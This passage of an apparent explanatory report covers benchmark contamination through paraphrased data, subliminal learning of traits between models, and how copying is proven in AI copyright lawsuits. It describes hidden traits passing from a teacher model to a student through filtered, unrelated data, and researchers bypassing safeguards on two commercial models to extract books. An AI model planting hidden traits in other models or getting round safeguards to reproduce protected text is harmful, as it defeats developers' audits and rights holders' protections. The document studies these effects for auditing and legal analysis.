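| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The models improved even on mysteries that had no retold version in the training data, so an auditor who checks each test question separately could miss inflated scores.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider this amount of contamination realistic because they estimate that about four in every 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP task. But beginner Python exercises are among the most common material in training sets, unlike murder mysteries such as MuSR's, so the experiment probably overstates the effect for most benchmarks. Part of the Olmo difference also arose because the uncontaminated model's score on the other mysteries fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent late in training.

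*MegaScience* (2025) reports the reverse experiment, in which researchers used a language model to remove test questions from four science datasets and compared models trained on each dataset before and after the removal. The overall score fell by 1.6, 0.5 and 0.2 points for three datasets and rose by 0.3 for the fourth. Removing test questions should not raise a score, so changes of a few tenths of a point may be chance. Only the largest drop is reasonable evidence that test questions had inflated a score, and it is much smaller than the gains in the MuSR experiment.

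People without access to the training data sometimes reword a benchmark and treat a drop in the score as a sign of contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) warns that this can mislead because rewording can make a model's answers better as well as worse. A model may get a question wrong in its published form and right in a new one, which memorisation of the test can't explain.

### Where paraphrase ends and practice begins

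Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K test question about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother, and a training question that asks the same about Diane, Alex and Allison with different numbers. The two questions have different answers, so they aren't paraphrases, but a model could memorise the steps and apply them to both. Yang and colleagues left open whether such pairs count as contamination.

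NVIDIA instructed its judge to count a training problem as contaminating if its solution reveals the test answer, or if it needs the same method and differs only in surface details or numbers. A shared topic or format did not count. The judge also rated each sample's unfair advantage from 0 to 4, and NVIDIA removed only samples rated 3 or higher. The removed samples included MATH-500 problems translated into Chinese, some of which asked for a number derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

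Spiesberger and colleagues use a broader definition that includes more general problems solvable with the same algorithm. One of their duplicates is code that flattens a nested list, which matches an MBPP task. Almost any Python course covers this. A model that learned it from ordinary code has learned what the test is meant to measure, so it is hard to see why this should count against the score.

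A better way to separate contamination from practice is to check whether the improvement carries over to other tests of the same skill. In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on retold MuSR mysteries, which raised its accuracy on MuSR from 66 to about 87 percent but didn't improve its score on a different set of detective puzzles. This suggests the model had mainly learned how MuSR mysteries work. However, it scored close to guessing on the other puzzles both before and after fine-tuning, so they may have been too hard to show any progress.

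Reworded MBPP tasks, by contrast, raised the score on the researchers' chosen comparison test, HumanEval, from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, while exact copies of the tasks did not raise it. The reworded tasks seem to have served as genuine practice. Whether a paraphrased question is harmful therefore depends partly on what people infer from the score. Someone who needs simple Python code may not care how the model learned to write it, but a researcher who takes the score as evidence of general reasoning could be badly wrong.

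### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from training data that doesn't appear to contain it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any sequence that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

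*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only when the teacher and student started from the same weights. One hypothesis is that making a model more likely to write certain numbers also makes it more likely to write certain unrelated words, such as "owl". A model with different weights would presumably have different accidental connections, so the same numbers would not have the same effect.

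Gisler and colleagues tested whether paraphrases can carry a trait too. They had a version of GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for a particular animal paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that did not closely preserve the meaning. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher and the preference for eagles 11.1 points higher. The effects for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

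The result for dolphins was almost the same, at 18.1 points, when the original sentences insulted dolphins and the paraphrases preserved the insults. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar transfer of a preference for tigers through paraphrases with Llama 3.1 8B.

In these experiments, the biased model wrote the paraphrases. A developer might instead hope to remove a trait by paraphrasing the data after the teacher has written it. Yanagisawa and colleagues paraphrased the prompts in a set of mathematics problems, and the student still acquired the trait in many cases. But they left the teacher's answers unchanged, and those were the text most likely to carry the trait. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a related effect could survive even when another model paraphrased every sample, and that the teacher and student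 did not need to start from the same model.

It is unclear how often any of this happens outside experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect appeared with LoRA but disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about favourite animals with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 percent with no system prompt. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9 percent.

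*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that another group also found the effect only with LoRA but sees this as a clue to how it works. The paraphrase experiment with dolphins can't settle the disagreement, because Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method. The effect is not limited to number sequences, since *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new kinds of training task.

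### Why a search by meaning can fail

The reworded duck problem influences a model through its meaning, and only the wording hides it, so an auditor can find it by searching for texts with a similar meaning and having a person or a model compare them. The owl numbers influence a model through the teacher's particular choices, whatever the numbers mean, so a search for texts about owls would return nothing. In the dolphin experiment, a search for texts about dolphins would return insults, and an auditor might conclude that the data would make a model dislike dolphins.

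An auditor who suspects a particular trait can test the student for it directly, or use influence scores to look for the training examples that produced it. But the auditor may not know which trait to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's trait would miss.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a method that starts from the data. If a teacher model wrote the data under a hidden instruction, the data should be more probable under that instruction than under others. The method searches for a readable instruction that fits the whole dataset, combining weak evidence from thousands of examples as pooled membership tests do. In the standard experiment, it reliably found an instruction that named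 the trait.

### What records would add

An auditor could avoid some of this work with a record of where each training text came from and what was done to it. For a reworded test question, the record would identify the original. For the owl numbers, it would identify the model that wrote them and that model's starting weights and instructions. The auditor could then test that model for unwanted traits, which Gisler and colleagues suggest may still work when inspecting the data does not.

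Some developers already keep parts of such a record. NVIDIA stores the source and a quality score with the machine-translated documents it keeps for training in Indian languages. The K2-Horizon developers log every line their decontamination filter removes. An auditor can use that log to check for wrongly deleted texts, but needs the remaining data to find paraphrases the filter missed.

Records also have to cover the models that produced the data, and the data behind those models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs this history from technical reports, code and dataset descriptions. For four model releases, it found 1,060 cases in which one model or dataset had contributed to another, in chains of up to eight steps. It showed, for example, that Olmo 3's developers had trained it on data derived from IFEval, a benchmark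 they also used to evaluate it. Some of the connections were new to the developers.

The system can find only what developers have published, and Adhikesaven and colleagues found that papers and code were sometimes inconsistent with each other. They also caution that a model with few recorded connections may have worse documentation. Even a complete record would show only that a model trained on a paraphrased question or on a biased teacher's output. Measuring the effect on the model's score or preferences would require retraining.

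## Proving copying in copyright cases

A copyright claimant does not have to measure what a model learned from an article, because making a copy can be unlawful in itself. Most cases against AI companies concern either copying works to train a model or producing output that resembles those works. Proof of one is often weak evidence of the other, because a model can train on the council article without ever repeating a sentence of it, and a chatbot that searches the web can reproduce an article it never trained on.

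### Expression, facts and paraphrase

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the underlying ideas or facts. If a news article reports that a council raised bus fares by 2 percent, anyone may repeat that fact. The publisher's rights cover the article's wording and, to some extent, its selection and arrangement of material. A paraphrase that takes only the facts therefore doesn't infringe, but one that follows the article closely can, even if it changes most of the words.

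In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), a federal appeals court in New York considered English abstracts of Japanese business articles. It found that most of the abstracts infringed because they closely followed the originals' content and structure, but that those that took little more than facts did not infringe.

A score for similarity in meaning can't settle such a question, because independent reports on the same meeting can score highly without infringing.

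Paraphrasing also doesn't undo earlier copying. If a developer downloads the council article, has a model reword it and trains only on the new version, the download is still a copy. Whether that copy was lawful depends on the exceptions to copyright, not on the later rewording.

### What a claimant must prove

In the United States, the claimant must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression. A claimant without direct evidence of copying can show that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence. The defendant can then argue fair use, but must prove it. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market.

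Developers usually copy whole works for training, so in a claim about training, the parties mostly argue about whether the copying happened and whether it was fair use. Paraphrase mainly makes this copying harder to find. In a claim about output, the claimant also has to show that the output is substantially similar to the protected parts of the work, so a thorough paraphrase can defeat the claim even if the developer admits training on the original.

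EU law gives authors control over direct and indirect copies, including temporary and partial ones. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that even an 11-word extract could count as a partial copy if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. In *Mio and konektra* (2025), a dispute about furniture, the court held that infringement depends on whether the work's creative elements are recognisable in the later product. Under that test, an output with new wording could still infringe if it kept enough of the author's creative choices.

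The EU has no general fair use defence, but a 2019 directive lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved its rights. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. A publisher that opted out therefore needs evidence that the developer copied its articles, whether or not the model trained on the original wording.

### Rewritten training text in the ROSS case

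The most direct example of reworded training text comes from a dispute over a legal search engine. As Judge Montgomery-Reeves explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), ROSS hired a company to write roughly 25,000 memos to train its software, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions. The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short statements of law that Thomson Reuters' editors add to opinions in the Westlaw database. ROSS's product returned only passages from the opinions, not headnotes.

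Headnotes often follow the language of the opinion they describe, so a question that resembles a headnote could have come straight from the opinion, which nobody owns. To separate the two explanations, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared 2,830 questions with both the headnotes and the opinions. In his view, 2,243 of them (79 percent) were so close to the headnote and so unlike the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Bibas called such resemblance "strong circumstantial evidence of actual copying", according to the law firm FKKS.

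Lawyers could use the same comparison for news. If a developer's files contain a text that resembles both the council article and the council's press release, features it shares only with the article suggest that the developer used the article.

On 29 September 2026, the appeals court ruled that the headnotes were protected and that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS used them to build a direct competitor to Westlaw. ROSS did not contest the copying on appeal. Turning the headnotes into questions therefore neither hid the copying nor excused it. But these questions stayed very close to their sources, and both sides had the training memos, so the ruling doesn't show how a court would treat a looser paraphrase.

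Rights holders and their critics disagree about the ruling's reach. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, presents the rights holders' view. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Merger matters for paraphrase because there are few ways to word a short statement of a legal rule or a fare rise. Chatbot developers can also argue that their case is different because ROSS's software generated no new text.

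### Bartz v. Anthropic

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the main evidence of copying came from Anthropic. Three authors sued the company in 2024 over books used to train Claude. Ertan and colleagues note that the 2025 fair use ruling relied entirely on documents and admissions, without any technical analysis of the model's behaviour. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books.

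Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each of Anthropic's uses of the books. In his summary, which Barry Sookman (2025) reproduces, he called training "exceedingly transformative" and found it fair. He also found it fair to scan print books that Anthropic had bought, because the scans merely replaced the paper copies. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and he found that it had no right to keep pirated copies in a permanent central library.

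Alsup also suggested that pirating an available book would infringe even if a developer immediately used the copy for training and then discarded it. He did not decide the case on that basis because Anthropic had kept its copies (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). The ruling therefore leaves open what would happen to a developer that downloaded a pirated book, paraphrased it and deleted the original. The developer would still have copied the book, but a search of its final training data might not reveal that.

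The parties settled for $1.5 billion before a trial on the pirated library. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train* (2026) reports that payments are about $3,000 per book and that claims were filed for about 91 percent of more than 482,000 books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that she rejected objections that the sum was too small, and that some authors and publishers who opted out are still suing.

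Both sides could describe the outcome as a success. Anthropic's deputy general counsel stressed that the ruling on training remained in force, while the authors' lawyer called the settlement the largest known copyright recovery. To show copying, the claimants could identify books from the pirated collections that Anthropic had downloaded, so they did not need to find traces of each book in Claude.

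Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court reached a similar result on training for different reasons. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) summarises his decision that Meta's training on 13 authors' books was fair use, on a record without evidence of market harm. Even with prompts designed to elicit memorised text, experts could not get Meta's Llama models to produce more than 50 words from any of the books. This finding weakened the argument that Llama could replace the books, but it did not cast doubt on Meta's copying of them.

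### Reproduced lyrics in GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests, and this output was central to the case. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA.

The court compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data. Because the lyrics were long and complex, it ruled out coincidence and concluded that the models had memorised them. It treated the memorised lyrics in the models as copies and the outputs as further infringements. It held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. Some outputs contained errors, but the court still found the lyrics' original elements recognisable in them.

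OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and that the text and data mining exception applied. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made to assemble training data, but not lyrics memorised in the model. The judgment was open to appeal. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model that does not store its training images is not itself an infringing copy. Courts may therefore disagree about when a model's weights contain a copy.

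Copying of lyrics is unusually easy to prove by GEMA's method because the same words appear on many websites, and models are more likely to memorise repeated text. A model trained on the council article only once, or only on a paraphrase of it, would probably not reproduce the article, so the method would yield no evidence even if the developer had copied it unlawfully.

### Summaries that replace the original

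Claims about summaries test the boundary between facts and expression more directly. Federal judges in New York reached different results in three rulings in 2025:

- In April, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over bullet-point summaries of its articles. They differed from the originals in style, tone, length and sentence structure.
- In October, Stein allowed authors to pursue a claim over ChatGPT's output about their novels, including a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. He thought a reasonable jury could find it substantially similar to the book.
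- In November, Judge Colleen McMahon allowed a group of publishers to pursue a similar claim in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. They had given examples in which Cohere's system went beyond the facts and copied expression or closely followed an article's organisation and style.

The rulings are compatible. A list that says fares will rise and the night route won't open takes little but facts from the council article. A 400-word retelling that keeps the reporter's anecdotes, comparisons and order takes much more, and readers may no longer need the original.

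All three decisions came at an early stage, when the judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true. They established that paraphrased output can support a claim but did not decide whether the companies had infringed.

Part of the proof is easier when a chatbot searches the web. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software fetches pages and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. A log of the fetched pages can show which article was in the input, so the claimant need not infer this from the answer's wording or prove that the model trained on the article.

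### The New York Times case

The largest pending case, which combines claims about training and output, includes suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by *The New York Times*, other news publishers and authors. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use and related claims without a trial. By mid-November he had allowed 56 outside briefs but had not ruled.

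OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works instead of reproducing them. News publishers call this unlicensed copying that creates competing products. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers also contend that both training and RAG serve the articles' original purpose of informing readers, and that the companies' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalise.

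The US government supports OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation considers the training probably fair but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers.

The parties have also disputed technical evidence about output. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. At that rate, 1.2 per million, a billion conversations would include about 1,200 cases. Many conversations have nothing to do with news, so the rate for questions about articles could be much higher. The count also excludes close paraphrases,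 which are the subject of the claims about summaries.

The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would total $8.1 billion if every article qualified separately. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of articles and argues against counting damages per article. Evidence that a developer used some of a newspaper's archive may therefore establish infringement but not the size of the award.

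### Company records, extraction and statistical tests

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Messages, download logs and source code can show where a developer got a work, when it copied the work and what its software did next. In the New York Times case, OpenAI also let the publishers' lawyers search training data on machines it supplied.

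A search for an article's exact wording in the training data would miss a paraphrase, but the developer's files might still include the original download or the program that reworded it. Discovery works best when lawyers request records from the earlier stages of data preparation as well as the final training set. It fails if the developer never kept those records or has deleted them.

Extraction requires only access to the model. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four commercial models would continue the opening of a book and then keep reproducing the text. Two models complied directly, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards on the other two. Extraction did not always succeed.

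To count as extracted, text had to form a nearly verbatim passage of at least 100 words in the original order. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a blog that published a ChatGPT-written summary of the paper, gives these results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers caution against using these figures to rank the models, because the settings differed and the tests covered few books. Even the lowest figure represents about 3,200 words.

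Long matches are strong evidence of copying because they are very unlikely to occur by chance. Suppose a model that had never seen a passage from a novel could still predict each next word correctly 90 percent of the time, which is a very generous assumption. It would get 100 words in a row right with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. For a match of several thousand words, the only realistic explanation is that the model trained on the text.

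Extraction can't establish where the developer got the text, because the model would produce the same passage whether it had trained on a purchased copy, a pirated one or long quotations on other websites. The difference between purchased and pirated copies was crucial in Bartz. Extraction is also a poor test for paraphrased training data, since a model that trained only on a rewording couldn't have memorised the original sentences.

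| Evidence | What it can show best | If the developer trained only on a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Company records | Which copy the developer made, and when | Can still reveal the original and the rewriting |
| Extraction | That the model memorised long passages | Probably finds nothing |
| Statistical tests | That training on a text or collection is more likely | Gives weaker evidence, sometimes almost none |

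None of the rulings above relied on a membership inference test. Statistical tests could matter more in future cases if defendants admit less than Anthropic did, as Ertan and colleagues expect some will. The next question is whether an American judge would let a jury hear such evidence.

### The Daubert standard

Federal judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear the results. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether researchers can test the method and have done so, whether it has gone through peer review, its error rate, the standards for applying it, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. The method must also help to answer a question that matters in the case. The party that calls the expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable.

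Membership inference meets the criteria of testing and publication reasonably well. Its error rate is the main difficulty, because suitable comparison articles are hard to find and near-copies in the training data can cause false positives. There is also no generally accepted way to run the test in a copyright dispute.

Ertan and colleagues argue that a membership claim can't be reliable evidence if paraphrasing the training text can invalidate it. That standard seems too strict for positive results, because paraphrase mostly makes a test miss texts that the developer used. An expert could still present a positive result as weak evidence that the developer used the text, but couldn't present a negative result as evidence that it didn't.

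A judge might still exclude the result if it could mislead a jury. Jurors could easily take a 1 percent false positive rate to mean that the accusation is 99 percent likely to be true, although the actual probability also depends on the other evidence.

### A weak signal and the burden of proof

In a US civil case, the claimant has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. This applies to all the evidence together, so a single test doesn't have to reach 50 percent by itself. If a positive result multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio R, the probability of copying passes 50 percent when

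probability before the test > 1/(1 + R)

The table applies this to results from Ertan and colleagues' experiments. The last row uses the earlier example of 20 positives among 1,000 articles. It assumes that errors are independent and that the developer trained on paraphrases of either all the articles or none.

| Evidence | R | Probability needed before the test |
|---|---|---|
| One positive, average attack, LoRA, paraphrases | 2 | 33% |
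| One positive, average attack, LoRA, originals | 6 | 14% |
| One positive, ratio attack, full fine-tuning, paraphrases | 86 | 1.1% |
| 20 positives in 1,000, average attack, LoRA, paraphrases | about 50 | 2% |

These figures come from a small fine-tuned model and would probably be much less favourable for text that a large model saw once during pretraining. The pooled result in the last row also applies to the archive as a whole, so if the developer used only half of it, the test could provide strong evidence of copying without showing which articles to count for damages.

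The publisher may have other evidence that raises the starting probability, such as the article's presence in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers use. If the publisher's server logs show that the developer's own crawler downloaded the article, the test may be unnecessary, because the logs already prove that the developer made a copy.

National law sets the standard of proof in the EU, and it can be higher. A German judge must normally be convinced enough to set reasonable doubts aside, but need not be absolutely certain. No fixed percentage applies, but if a judge required a 95 percent probability of copying, a publisher starting at 50 percent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. A single positive result with a ratio of 6 would fall well short.

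A weak signal may be more useful early in a case. To reach discovery in the United States, a claimant needs only plausible allegations, not proof by a preponderance of the evidence. EU law also lets courts order a defendant to produce evidence once the claimant has presented reasonably available evidence for its claim. A publisher could use a statistical result to support a request for the developer's records, then rely on those records to prove copying.

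### Laws that require disclosure

Some laws require developers to publish information about their training data whether or not anyone sues. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's template covers the main public datasets, the use of licensed and user data, and web crawling. Providers generally have to list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content collected, with a lower requirement for small companies. A large newspaper's website would probably appear on the list, but the local paper that published the council article might not. The summary doesn't have to name individual articles.

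The template also covers synthetic data, including text that other models generated for training. A provider that paraphrased web pages in bulk should therefore disclose that it used synthetic text and name the models that produced it, but it doesn't have to link each paraphrase to its original.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. It covers systems released since 2022, with a few exceptions such as those for national security. Among other things, developers must disclose:

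- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- whether the data include copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
- how the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and why;
- whether the developer used synthetic data generation.

Answers to the questions about modification and synthetic data could reveal that a developer rewrote its training text. Like the EU summary, they would not show whether the developer rewrote the council article. A publisher could still use the answers to decide what to request in discovery, such as the original inputs to the paraphrasing software.

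Rights holders generally want enough detail to check for their own works, while developers object that detailed lists would expose trade secrets. The AI company xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, partly on those grounds.

French senators proposed a different solution that month. Under their bill, a court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some evidence from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider would then have to prove otherwise. The rule would make weak signals, including traces that survive paraphrase, much more useful to publishers. It would also make false positives more harmful, because a developer that had never used the article would need records complete enough to prove that neither the original nor a paraphrase was in its training data.
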